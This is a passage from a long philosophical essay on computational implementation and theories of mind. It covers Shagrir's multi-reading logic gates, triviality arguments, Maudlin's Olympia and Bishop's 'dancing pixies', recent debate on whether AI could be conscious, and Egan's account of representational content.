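| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
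| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The two readings give the standard truth tables for AND and OR.

| How many inputs are 1 | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only one | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The circuit described earlier computes AND if high voltage means 1 and OR if high voltage means 0. One can say that both descriptions use the same two kinds of voltage under different names. Renaming can't explain the difference between the two readings of Shagrir's device, because 3 volts belongs with 1 volt on the strict reading and with 7 volts on the lenient one.

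The two readings meet the conditions we have considered equally well. Both hold for every combination of inputs, so they meet the counterfactual condition. Both use the same wires, with separate parts for separate inputs. Each is defined by a single threshold, 5 volts for one and 2.5 volts for the other, so neither is more natural or noticeably simpler.

### Several complex automata at once

One small gate would pose little problem by itself, but Shagrir claims that we can combine such gates into systems that implement several complicated automata at once.

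A row of four of these gates computes four ANDs on the strict reading and four ORs on the lenient one. A reading has to assign the same value to the same voltage everywhere, so we can't get AND, OR, AND, OR by switching readings from gate to gate. But we can get this sequence by adding a second kind of gate, which is an AND gate on both readings. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one input is low, and middle otherwise. If we alternate the two kinds, starting with the second kind, the row computes four ANDs on the strict reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the lenient one.

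Suppose each gate receives the previous gate's output and one new voltage, the first gate starts with 7 volts, and a middle output is always 3 volts.

| Gate | Inputs in volts | Output in volts | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND/AND | 7, 3 | 3 | 1 AND 0 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| AND/OR | 3, 1 | 3 | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| AND/AND | 3, 8 | 3 | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
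| AND/OR | 3, 8 | 3 | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 OR 1 = 1 |

Even a system made only of AND/AND gates performs two calculations at once, and the same voltages give the answer 0 in one and 1 in the other. With 3 volts on both inputs, for example, one AND gate computes that 0 and 0 give 0, and the other computes that 1 and 1 give 1.

Shagrir generalizes from this to automata with any number of gates, and to memory, whose 0s and 1s we can sort by voltage in the same way. He claims that the laws of nature allow someone to build a system that simultaneously implements a given complex automaton and another with as many gates and as much memory. He offers no mathematical proof, and he doesn't say that ordinary objects have this ability. He thinks the technology probably exists, though the system would be expensive and inefficient.

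Three bands of voltage aren't enough for the general result. Shagrir also describes a gate that is supposed to compute exclusive-or (1 if exactly one input is 1) on the strict reading and NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) on the lenient reading, but no such gate is possible. If the inputs are 3 volts and 7 volts, they count as 0 and 1 on the strict reading, so exclusive-or requires a high output, but both count as 1 on the lenient reading, so NAND requires a low output.

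We can solve the problem by adding a fourth band, dividing the range at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 volts. On one reading, everything above 5 volts is 1. On the other, the two middle bands are 1 and the two outer bands are 0. Each band then stands for a different pair of digits, one from each reading, so a gate can compute any function of one digit and any function of the other. This establishes Shagrir's general conclusion, though the second reading is somewhat unnatural because it groups the lowest and highest voltages together. The result is also less surprising, since a wire that carries two independent digits is a little like a cable that carries two radio stations.

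Chalmers accepts that one system can implement two computations at once. He says a powerful computer might run two AI programs at the same time, and a single piece of matter could then have two minds. For him, the important point is that very few systems implement any particular complex automaton, and Shagrir agrees. But this doesn't settle which of the two computations a scientist should attribute to the system.

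### Letting content decide

Shagrir's own answer is that content decides. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, argues for this in four steps:

1. A cognitive system can implement several formal structures at the same time.
2. When scientists say what it computes, they count only the structure that underlies the task they are studying.
3. So something besides implementation has to determine which structure that is.
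4. Part of what determines it is the content of the system's states, meaning what they represent.

His example feeds the same two inputs to the AND/OR gate and to another gate, which computes exclusive-or on the strict reading and OR on the lenient one. On the strict reading, the pair adds two binary digits, with the AND gate supplying the left-hand digit of the answer, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for 2. On the lenient reading, both gates compute OR, so the pair gives 11 whenever at least one input is 1. If we use the device for addition, we describe it by the strict reading. Another device used for addition may have no lenient reading, because its circuits detect only two levels. We would still say that the two devices perform the same computation.

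Shagrir argues that cognitive science works in the same way. Mary and Paul may each have a brain area that computes the depth of a scene from small differences between what their two eyes see. If one of Mary's neurons happens to have three stable levels, her brain implements an extra structure that Paul's doesn't. Vision scientists would ignore the extra structure and give both areas the same description. Other creatures could have an area physically identical to Mary's in their auditory system, where it uses the extra structure to compute some property of sounds. Shagrir expects scientists to describe that area differently from Mary's.

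Shagrir claims only that content selects one of the structures that a system already implements. The description of that structure can then leave content out. He rejects Tyler Burge's view that a specific content, such as being green, belongs in the description of a computation. The adder computes the same thing whether its digits represent numbers or coloured hats. Shagrir's argument doesn't assume any particular theory of what gives states their content.

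In 2010, Sprevak defended the role of content by asking what two computers have in common when they compute the same function. One calculator may use Arabic numerals for input and output, and another Roman numerals. The numerals have different shapes, and the calculators' intermediate steps may differ too. Yet both calculators add, and the obvious explanation is that their inputs and outputs represent the same numbers.

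In his 2022 book, Shagrir develops the argument into a full account. On this account, a computing system implements some formal structure, some of its physical magnitudes represent things, and the function from its inputs to its outputs preserves a relation among the things represented. For example, when the adder receives 1 and 1 and gives 10, the preserved relation is addition, because 10 is binary for 2, the sum of the numbers its inputs represent. Rocks, stomachs and hurricanes don't compute, because they represent nothing. Shagrir allows that any physical system could compute something in the right circumstances, but he doesn't find this modest kind of pancomputationalism worrying.

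### Identifying a computation without content

Several philosophers accept the AND/OR gate example but deny that it shows that computation requires content. One reply is that the device computes a single function with three values: low, middle and high. Both AND and OR follow from this function, so we can describe the device's computation fully without asking what any voltage represents. Scheutz's characteristic automaton would support this reply, since here it is the three-valued automaton.

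Shagrir concedes that this deeper structure exists but denies that it is what scientists mean by the computation. If it were, the adder whose circuits detect three levels would perform a different computation from the one whose circuits detect two, even when we use both for the same sums. He also describes a case that may have no deeper structure. A device could implement one computation in the sign of its electric charges and another in its temperature, which depends on the strength of the currents, not their sign. This case seems weaker to me than that of the adders.

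 A critic could treat the sign and the temperature together as one combined state, so the two adders make the better answer.

Piccinini replies that a system's function includes its interactions with its surroundings. A computer interacts through its keyboard and display, and an animal through its senses and muscles. Suppose that any output above 2.5 volts makes a robot's arm move. The lenient reading then matches what the arm does, so we can choose it without mentioning content.

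Shagrir responds by imagining a different arm, which moves slowly at a middle voltage and fast at a high voltage. We can count either fast movement alone or all movement as 1, so both readings are possible again. Requiring a specific physical movement would rule this out, but the computation would then depend on the physical character of the outputs, and a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a human being.

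The arm also raises a difficulty for Shagrir. He assumes in his examples that a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. If middle and high voltages occur when something is nearby, and high voltages only when it is very close, then "above 2.5" represents one fact and "above 5" another. Both readings have content, so content alone doesn't determine which one applies. The task determines that, but a mechanist can say that a task is just a function. Content is most useful to Shagrir where a system has one clear subject matter, as with vision and hearing.

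The semantic view has another drawback. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* points out, if only systems that manipulate representations can compute, then a brain without neural representations doesn't compute at all. Explaining representation in terms of computation would also be circular. Shagrir replies that there is little evidence that computation explains representation. Egan, too, gives content a role in explanation but denies that it determines which computation a system performs.

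### Sprevak on the price of each theory

In 2018 Sprevak compared the triviality arguments of Hinckfuss, Searle, Putnam and Chalmers, and found that they differ in strength, scope and plausibility.

| Argument | Which systems | Which computations | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinckfuss | a pail of water in the sun | a human being's functional organization | the vast number of molecular arrangements |
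| Searle | any big enough wall | any program | an assertion, for which Copeland later supplied a proof |
| Putnam | every ordinary open system | one run of any automaton without inputs | a proof from two physical principles |
| Chalmers | systems with a clock and a dial | any automaton without inputs, including the transitions it doesn't make | an explicit construction |

Searle and Putnam make the most sweeping claims, but only Chalmers's argument survives the counterfactual condition.

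Sprevak holds that together they refute the classical mapping account, on which a structural match between a physical system and a formal model is enough for implementation. Because the account makes matching sufficient, a single system that matches a computation without performing it is a counterexample, so they don't have to show that everything computes everything. Schweizer, who keeps the mapping account, has to say that the rock does implement the automaton and that this is harmless.

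Richer theories can defeat the triviality arguments, but Sprevak thinks each has a drawback. A naturalness condition makes functional description depend on physics. The mechanistic account makes computing depend on functions, which may in turn depend on the system's history or users. The semantic view needs an account of content that doesn't itself rely on computation. Sprevak therefore welcomes the triviality arguments as a way of assessing a theory's drawbacks.

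He tentatively proposes pluralism, which means using different accounts of implementation in different contexts. The drawbacks of each account then matter less, because few of them arise in every context. Engineers can appeal to a designer's intentions because they aren't trying to explain what intentions are. A vision scientist can appeal to content if the aim is to explain how we see depth, rather than how anything comes to represent depth.

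*Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) is similarly flexible. It treats a computer architecture as a blueprint that may specify physical parts and content as well as formal structure. To measure how well a system resembles the blueprint, we count the specified features it has, then subtract the specified features it lacks and any extra features it has. Most objects score badly because they have no read/write head or tape. The paper leaves the list of features to engineers and doesn't say how high a score implementation requires.

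Shagrir is sympathetic to pluralism but warns that it doesn't make every account acceptable, since an account may be incoherent or may apply only to a narrow range of cases. Pluralism also does little to help Chalmers defend computational sufficiency. If two accounts differ on whether a system runs the computation that is enough for a mind, he needs a reason, independent of anyone's purposes, to prefer one of them.

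## What the arguments imply for computational theories of mind and consciousness

Triviality arguments have two steps. The first concludes that every physical system, or nearly every one, implements every computation. The second concludes that computational descriptions are therefore empty, so a science of the mind built on them explains nothing. Most replies attack the first step by adding conditions to the mapping account. A reply can also leave the mapping account unchanged and attack the second step.

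### Counting cards and labelling states

In *Computation in Context*, André Curtis-Trudel explains what "empty" would mean. If a robot about to cross an obstacle course implements every pathfinding algorithm, knowing that it implements a particular one doesn't tell us which way it will turn, because it also implements others that would turn the other way. Once it has crossed, we can always find an algorithm that fits the path it took, so no path could have proved us wrong. We also couldn't explain a laptop's slowness by saying that it uses selection sort, which needs roughly a million steps for a thousand numbers, instead of mergesort, which needs about ten thousand, because the laptop would be running both.

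Curtis-Trudel replies with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. Someone handed a pile of playing cards and asked "how many?" has to know whether to count cards or packs. The answer might be 52 or 1, or 104 if we count half-cards, and with some ingenuity we can get almost any number. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because once we have decided to count cards, 52 is the only right answer.

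On this view, implementation is a relation between a physical system, a computation, and a labelling scheme, which groups the system's physical states and assigns a formal value to each group. The rock implements every automaton, but under a different scheme each time. Once a scheme is fixed, we have to investigate a system to find out what it implements. People also have reasons for choosing their schemes. Chip designers put voltages near 0 in one group and voltages near 2 or 3 in another because they built the circuits to settle near those values. Neuroscientists group states by features such as how often a neuron fires, and such a scheme doesn't apply to a rock. Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is a general rule for choosing schemes, but points out that there is no agreed rule for choosing scientific models either.

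The comparison with counting shows that having many possible descriptions is harmless in itself, but it works because we decide what to count before we know the answer. Putnam builds his scheme from the rock's run and the automaton's run, so under it the rock could not have failed to implement the automaton. Curtis-Trudel says that even here we can predict that the rock will be in A next if it is in B now. That is true until 12:07, but we could make the same prediction from a clock. So the reply protects computational claims only when someone has a reason for the scheme that doesn't depend on the result. Engineers and neuroscientists usually have such a reason, and Curtis-Trudel agrees that describing the rock as a computer is unilluminating.

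This is a good defence of computational neuroscience, but it doesn't work as a defence of computational sufficiency, and Curtis-Trudel doesn't offer it as one. If implementing the right computation under some scheme or other is enough for having a mind, the rock has a mind. If the scheme must also be the one that suits the conversation, whether the rock has a mind depends on who is talking about it.

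### Giving up computational sufficiency

Schweizer gives up computational sufficiency, the thesis that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind. He can then accept that a bucket of water implements as many computations as anyone can find in it. He thinks the thesis was always odd. Geologists have no formula that settles whether any given mass of rock is a tectonic plate, and biologists have no such formula for brains. They apply these terms by degree and for convenience, and settle borderline cases by convention. Cognition likewise diminishes gradually from humans through birds and insects to amoebas. It would be surprising if one abstract condition separated everything that has a mind from everything that doesn't.

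Schweizer would start instead with the abilities that a science of the mind has to explain, such as learning a language, planning, or playing a game with rules. The bucket has none of these abilities, so there is nothing about it for a computational theory to explain. A real counterexample would be a system with these abilities that no computation could explain, perhaps because it did things that no Turing machine can do.

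This answers the bucket objection, but part of the problem returns when we explain behavior. On the mapping account, the brains of the two pupils who multiply by different methods each implement both methods. A psychologist who says that one pupil works through the digits while the other recalls a table must therefore mean that, for each pupil, only one of the mappings explains what that pupil does. Presumably a mapping explains more if it would also hold for other sums, if it uses separate parts of the brain, and if its states are natural groupings. Other philosophers put these conditions into the definition of implementation, but Schweizer still needs them as conditions on explanation.

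Convention can settle whether a borderline fragment of crust is a tectonic plate, because there is no further fact to get wrong, but it is much harder to believe that convention settles whether a crab in boiling water feels anything. Schweizer denies that having a mind is an intrinsic property, one that a thing has however it is classified, and regards the opposite view as a leftover from Descartes. His position is consistent, and it is persuasive for abilities such as planning. But anyone who thinks that whether a system has experiences is a fact independent of convention will still want to know whether computation could give it those experiences.

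### Dancing with Pixies

Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, argues that it could not. His target is the claim that a computer could have experiences purely because it runs a suitable program. He assumes that the claim is true of a robot and derives an absurdity:

1. Between being switched on and switched off, the robot has experiences, such as seeing red. It has them purely because its computer runs a certain program on the input from its sensors.
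2. The computer's material is irrelevant. A machine made of toilet rolls and stones would do, provided it went through the same computational states.
3. Once the input for the period is fixed, the computer goes through a single sequence of states with no branches.
4. By Putnam's method, we can map the successive conditions of any open physical system, such as a rock, onto that sequence.
5. So the rock goes through the same computational states as the robot, and has the same experiences.
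6. The same holds for every open system and every such program, so there are "little pixies dancing everywhere".

Some philosophers accept panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, but they usually have in mind a faint and simple kind of consciousness. On Bishop's argument, a pebble would have every experience that any program could produce, all at once. He concludes that the first premise is false.

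The rock has to match only one run of the program on one input, and one run was also enough for the robot to see red.

Douglas Hofstadter objected that we can write down mappings of this kind only after the program has run. Bishop answers that we could run the robot again on the same input. We would then know the whole sequence in advance, but anyone who thought the robot saw red the first time would still think it did the second time. So what we know about the sequence can't affect the robot's experience.

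Peter Fletcher, a computer scientist, raised a different objection. To recognize whether a string of letters belongs to some language, a machine must do more than go through the right states for that string, because a machine that went through those states whatever its input would recognize nothing. Bishop is willing to grant this for recognition, which is an ability, but thinks experience is different.

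Fletcher's point is a form of the counterfactual condition, which the rock fails. This condition blocks the move from the fourth step to the fifth, so Bishop has to show that experience doesn't depend on what a system would have done in other circumstances.

### Maudlin's Olympia

The philosopher Tim Maudlin had already designed a machine to test this in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). He relies on the principle that what a system experiences during a period depends on its physical activity during that period, which most people who regard the mind as physical would find plausible. So if two systems go through the same activity, an idle object attached to one of them should make no difference to what it experiences.

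Suppose that running a particular program on a particular tape is enough for some experience. Maudlin's construction then goes roughly as follows.

1. Build an ordinary Turing machine for the program, using water. The tape is a row of troughs, with a full trough for 1 and an empty one for 0. A moving arm fills and empties them according to the machine's rules. Maudlin calls this machine Klara.
2. Run Klara on the tape, and record which trough the arm visits at each step and what it does there.
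3. Build a second machine, Olympia, with the troughs laid out in the order of those visits. If Klara returned to a trough, Olympia has several troughs for it, joined by pipes. Her arm follows no rules. It passes once along the row and carries out the recorded actions.
4. Olympia repeats Klara's run, but fails the counterfactual condition because her arm would do the same things on any other tape.
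5. To correct this, attach a copy of Klara at each step, set to the state that Klara had reached at that point. A float in each trough detects whether the water is at the expected level. If it isn't, Olympia's arm stops and the copy takes over.
6. Olympia would now respond correctly to any tape. On the original tape no float is triggered, and all the copies stand idle.

Olympia meets the counterfactual condition and implements the program only while the copies are attached. Yet the machine's arm moves along the row of troughs in the same way, filling some and emptying others, whether or not the copies are attached.

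Functionalists seem to have two uncomfortable options. If they keep the counterfactual condition, they have to say that attaching machinery that never moves can make Olympia conscious. If they drop it, they have to say that the arm and the troughs are enough for consciousness, and they lose their main answer to Putnam. Maudlin's example also avoids the strange groupings of physical states that make Putnam's rock easy to dismiss, because a full trough stands for 1 throughout.

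### Can unused possibilities affect experience?

In his paper on counterfactuals, Bishop reaches the same dilemma by removing parts of a robot's program. His first robot, R1, looks at a red square the whole time, and its program contains every branch it would need for other inputs. Bishop deletes the branches R1 didn't take, one at a time, until the robot can follow only one path. On this input, every robot in the series does exactly the same things.

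If the last robot has no experience, the experience of red must have vanished at one deletion or faded over many. Either way, removing instructions that a robot was never going to carry out changed its experience. Bishop finds this incredible and concludes that all the robots see red equally well.

Bishop models the argument on one by Chalmers, who imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. Chalmers thinks it implausible that the person's experience would fade along the way, because they would then be badly wrong about their own experience while thinking and talking as before. Bishop reports Chalmers's objection that the new version is different because the last robot "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Unlike the silicon chips, Bishop's deletions remove the system's ability to respond differently to other inputs, so the last robot would still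 report a red square if we showed it a blue one. Because it no longer judges anything, it is hardly a reasonable being who is mistaken about its own experience.

Bishop replies by supposing that the camera's connection to R1's frame store, the memory that holds the current image, breaks and leaves a red square there permanently. R1 will report red whatever is in front of it. But its program is intact and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same, much as a person might hallucinate red. Bishop concludes that a lack of sensitivity to input makes no difference to R1's experience.

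The example doesn't show enough to support his argument. R1 has lost its sensitivity to the room, but its program would still respond differently if someone changed the numbers in the frame store. In this way R1 is like Chalmers's blind, deaf and paralysed person. The last robot has lost this inner sensitivity as well.

Bishop also says that if unused instructions affected experience, the influence would have to be non-physical. But the instructions are stored in the robot's memory, so deleting them is a physical change. A functionalist can say that experience depends on how a system is physically organized as well as on what happens in it. Many ordinary properties also depend on both. For example, a thermostat can be controlling a room's temperature during an hour when the temperature never drifts and the heating never comes on. If someone cuts the thermostat's wire during that hour, it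 stops controlling the temperature, although nothing else changes.

The dispute is about whether having an experience is more like controlling a room's temperature, which depends partly on what the system would do in other conditions, or more like a bell ringing. Whether a bell is ringing doesn't depend on what it would have done if someone had hit it harder. Maudlin's principle is attractive because seeing red seems to most people to be something that happens, like the ringing. But this is an impression about experience, and functionalists can reasonably refuse to treat it as proof.

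Other functionalists try to avoid the choice. Eric Barnes replied to Maudlin in 1991 that a computation needs the right causal history. An empty trough makes Klara's arm act as it does, whereas the troughs have no such effect on Olympia's arm. Colin Klein argued in 2008 that running a program depends only on the dispositions of the parts active in that run. A system could then run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on others. This seems natural for ordinary machines, since a calculator with a broken 9 key is still adding when somebody enters 2 + 3.

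Klein's approach also exposes a gap in Bishop's argument. Even if Bishop is right that deleting the unused branches changes nothing, the resulting clockwork robot's computer still has separate registers, and its parts still interact to cause each step. To extend his argument to the rock, Bishop needs Putnam's free grouping of physical conditions, which the deletions don't justify. Someone could therefore accept that the clockwork robot sees red but deny that the rock does, by requiring separate parts or natural states. That view would be odd, but much less odd than the view that every rock is conscious.

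### The abstraction fallacy

The recent debate about whether AI systems could be conscious depends partly on the same questions. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero and colleagues classify fourteen objections to consciousness in digital computers by level and by three degrees of force. An objection may apply at the level of the function from inputs to outputs, the algorithm that computes it, or the physical material. A first-degree objection counts against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, but leaves open whether a digital computer could be conscious. If correct, a second-degree objection would show that consciousness in digital computers is improbable in practice, and a third-degree objection would show that it is impossible.

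By this classification, the triviality arguments have only the first degree of force. If rocks and laptops run the same programs, running a program can't be what makes something conscious, but a laptop could still be conscious for some other reason. It is easy to mistake an argument with the first degree of force for one with the third.

In March 2026 Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published an argument that is meant to have the third degree of force. The paper attracted over 28,000 downloads in six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), which also notes that he is not speaking for his employer. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, accuses functionalists of mistaking an abstract description for a physical process. He reasons as follows:

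1. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously. A circuit may settle near 0 or near 5 volts, but this only makes it stable.
2. Treating everything near 5 volts as the symbol 1 is a further step, which he calls alphabetization. It takes an agent, the "mapmaker", to assign physical states to a finite set of symbols.
3. The mapmaker needs concepts for the symbols to stand for, and forms them from experience. We get the concept of red by extracting what many experiences of red have in common.
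4. So there is no computation without a conscious being. Consciousness comes first, then concepts, then computation, and functionalists have the order backwards.

His main example is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. The sequence represents Beethoven's Fifth under one scheme, the same melody backwards under another, and a series of share prices under a third. Nothing about the voltages makes any of these interpretations more correct than the others.

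Lerchner also argues that the meaning of a computer's symbols has no effect on what the computer does. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and pain plays no part in it. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without producing any glucose. He says a robot body wouldn't make a program conscious either, because its sensors only turn heat or light into more numbers for the program, and a weather model doesn't become weather when we connect it to live instruments. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical dynamics, not its program.

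The argument that every computation needs an interpreter is broader than the pixies argument, because it doesn't depend on the claim that rocks implement computations. If it is right, even a laptop needs an interpreter, however many counterfactuals it satisfies and however closely its parts correspond to the program's.

The second step is close to Searle's claim that we assign computation to physical systems, and the third goes beyond what a functionalist has to accept. In Chalmers's account, a formal state is a place in a pattern of transitions and has no meaning. The lamp switch has a state that plays the role of Even whether or not anybody has thought about even numbers. Lerchner's examples of abstract states are "Pain" and "Red", which he takes to be concepts in somebody's mind. Starting from that assumption, he unsurprisingly concludes that computation needs a mind.

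Lerchner also has trouble accounting for the mapmaker's own brain. He says an organism's metabolism divides its surroundings into discrete states directly, without an inner reader. But if a physical process can draw such distinctions without an interpreter, he needs to explain why the thresholds in a circuit can't. He answers that an organism's physical constitution gives it experience. He would still have to show that experience depends on that constitution, which the argument about maps doesn't do.

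The argument also doesn't reach the third degree of force. Even if running a program never makes a computer conscious, the computer's physics still might, as Lerchner allows for artificial systems in general. He says we have no reason to believe this of a silicon chip. He may be right, but that wouldn't make it impossible.

### Bishop and Nasuto against mechanistic accounts

The mechanistic account of computation seems to answer Lerchner because it identifies a system's computational states by how its parts work, without an interpreter. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Lerchner against this reply in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They consider the account an advance in explaining what brains do, but they do not think it explains consciousness.

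Their central argument relies on the premise that different materials can support the same computation. They argue that if a brain and a chip both perform it, the computation can't be identical with either of them. It must be a type to which both belong, and somebody has to decide which of their differences to ignore. Describing the mechanism carefully makes the type narrower, but it remains an abstraction. They make the same point about David Kaplan and Carl Craver's rule that a computational model explains a system only if it maps onto the parts of the real mechanism. They say a model that meets this requirement describes the system better but is still only a description.

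Miłkowski tries to remove the mapmaker by appealing to evolution, so that natural selection determines what a brain area computes. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, and that a mechanism with a single evolutionary history can still fit several computational descriptions. Their example is a gate that computes AND if high voltage means true and OR if low voltage means true.

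Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness needs metabolism. An organism keeps producing the parts that keep it alive, so it has something to lose, while a robot has no stake in what happens to it. They support this with a robot that Nasuto and others built, controlled by living rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but the robot showed no sign of understanding or agency. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolic organization of a whole organism.

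The argument about types would also count against self-maintaining metabolism, which is itself a type. We ignore many differences between a bacterium and a whale when we say that both have it, and Bishop and Nasuto even allow that an artificial system could have the right dynamics. If self-maintenance can be a real feature of such different things, a pattern of causes can be a real feature too, even though it is a type. The robot with rat neurons is not evidence for metabolism over computation either, because no functionalist would expect a dish of cultured neurons to have the organization of a mind. As for the gate, Bishop and Nasuto concede that fewer readings fit a system as it becomes more complex.

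The arguments better support the narrower claim that an accurate computational model of a brain doesn't show that whatever it leaves out is irrelevant to experience. No account of implementation can show this either, so functionalists need a separate argument, such as Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons.

### Separating labels from causal organization

Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai published two papers in June 2026 that try to answer the whole family of mapmaker arguments. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, they accept the example of the melody but deny that it tells us much about implementation. Describing a system computationally, they argue, involves choices at three levels:

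- **Labels:** whether to call a voltage "1", "0" or a musical note.
- **Variables:** where the system ends, which of its quantities to track, and which ways of interfering with it to consider.
- **Grain:** how finely to divide its states. Once the variables are fixed, the system's own responses can determine this, for example by showing which division best predicts what will follow an intervention.

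Only the labels in a computational description are arbitrary, since renaming high voltage from 1 to 0 changes none of our predictions about the system's behaviour. We can still choose the wrong variables, because intervening on them might not have the effects we predicted. Ma and Kanai therefore require any computational property that could matter to consciousness to stay the same when we rename the system's variables, and to consist in how the system's parts constrain one another and respond to intervention.

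Whether the gate computes AND or OR depends on how someone labels its voltages. But under either labeling, the output voltage is high only when both inputs are high, and this would be true even if nobody had labeled the voltages. A functionalist can base a theory on that pattern rather than on the labels.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) apply the idea to simulations. Their example is a system with two variables, *x* and *y*, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, *x* takes the old value of *y*. The new *y* is 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the current input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is *x*. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the system outputs 0, 0, 1, 0. Four different devices could produce this series.

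| Device | Right outputs on this run | Right outputs on other inputs | Lasting parts that play the roles of *x* and *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| two registers that update each other | yes | yes | yes |
| a circuit with new parts for every step | yes | yes, up to a fixed length | no |
| a table of outputs for every series of inputs | yes | yes | no |
| a player that repeats the recorded outputs | yes | no | no |

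Interfering with the devices shows how they differ. After the second input, *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. If we set *y* to 1, the two registers will output 1 at the next step instead of 0. The player will still output 0, and the table has no part we could set. In the circuit we can change *y* for one step, but to hold it at 1 we would have to change a new part at each step.

Lerchner's point about simulated photosynthesis now looks less decisive. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on this kind of organization, anything that has the organization is conscious, even if we call it a simulation. They claim that an opponent has to name the relevant feature that a simulation lacks. Metabolism would be a proper answer, and the argument would then be about whether experience needs metabolism. Kanai and Ma don't say that consciousness does depend on this organization, or that present computers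 have it.

This position has two weak points, the choice of variables and the choice of measure. Lerchner could say that deciding which interventions to consider amounts to choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai rightly answer that a bad choice leads to failed predictions, but there may be several good choices. Shagrir's gate with three levels of voltage behaves as predicted on both the strict and the lenient reading, whatever we do to its inputs. We would then have to use the choice of grain to decide between the readings, and *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* concedes that different measures can select different grains. The choice of measure may therefore matter a lot. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's causal power over itself, also looks for organization that doesn't depend on an observer, but its supporters have used it to argue that a computer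 could simulate a conscious system perfectly without sharing its experience.

Olympia also poses a problem for Kanai and Ma's account. They treat the machine as a problem for cruder forms of functionalism, but their own conditions depend on how a system would respond to interventions that never take place. They could perhaps exclude Olympia because different parts take over when a float is triggered, much as they exclude the circuit with new parts for every step. That reply wouldn't work for Bishop's robot, because its unused branches are stored in the same memory as the rest of its program and would run on the same processor. Deleting those branches changes how the robot would respond, so by Kanai and Ma's conditions it could also change what the robot experiences while it stares at the red square.

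## Egan's account of what representational content does in a computational theory

When researchers explain how an animal finds the edge of a table, they describe a computation in its brain, usually in terms of what the cells represent, such as edges or the position of a hand. Frances Egan has argued since the 1990s that we should take the cells and the computation literally but treat most of the talk about edges and hands as a way of presenting the theory. Shagrir disagrees because he thinks that what a brain's states represent helps determine what the brain computes.

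### Two mappings for one adder

Egan's usual example is a device that adds. The mapping account maps physical states to formal ones with a single function, but *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* uses two. The first, the realization function, groups the device's physical states into vehicles, the states or structures that play the causal role and can carry content. The second, the interpretation function, assigns a number to each vehicle.

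Suppose a calculator adds 53 and 47, and stores each number as seven high (H) or low (L) voltages.

| | First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Vehicle | LHHLHLH | LHLHHHH | HHLLHLL |
| Voltages | 0.2, 4.9, 5.1, 0.1, 4.8, 0.3, 5.0 | 0.1, 5.0, 0.2, 4.9, 5.1, 4.8, 5.0 | 5.0, 4.9, 0.3, 0.1, 5.1, 0.2, 0.1 |

The realization function maps the bottom row to the middle one, and it maps 4.8 and 5.1 volts to the same value. The interpretation function maps the middle row to the top one by reading each pattern as a binary number. The middle row describes the same causal process as the bottom row, but in less detail. The numbers in the top row don't cause one another, and 100 is related to 53 and 47 only as their sum.

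The device can add if its causal organization maps onto addition in this way over a sufficient range of inputs. Whether it is adding at a given moment depends on whether it is receiving inputs that we can interpret as numbers to be added.

Because Egan separates the two mappings, she can be a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. She considers vehicles as real as anything else in a well-confirmed science, but thinks we assign content partly to suit our purposes.

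### Marr's edge-detection filter

Egan's main example from science is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision, published in 1982. The filter takes as input the brightness at each point of the retinal image and computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian blurs the image by replacing each point's brightness with a weighted average of the brightness around it, which removes specks and other noise. The Laplacian then measures how quickly the rate of change of brightness is itself changing across the image.

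A simplified version works on a single row of points. To blur the row, we double each point's brightness, add the brightness of its two neighbours, and divide by four. To get the output at each point, we add its two neighbours' blurred values and subtract twice its own. We assume that the brightness stays the same beyond both ends of the row.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
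| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After blurring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The output changes from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. This change of sign is called a zero-crossing. If filters with narrow and wide blurs produce zero-crossings in the same place, the scene probably contains a physical boundary there, such as the edge of a table.

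This description of the filter mentions numbers and a function, but no tables. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2014) calls it a function-theoretic characterization. It attributes what she calls mathematical content to the filter: the inputs represent the function's arguments, and the outputs represent its values. She thinks this content is essential to the mechanism, because a mechanism that computed a different function would be a different computational mechanism.

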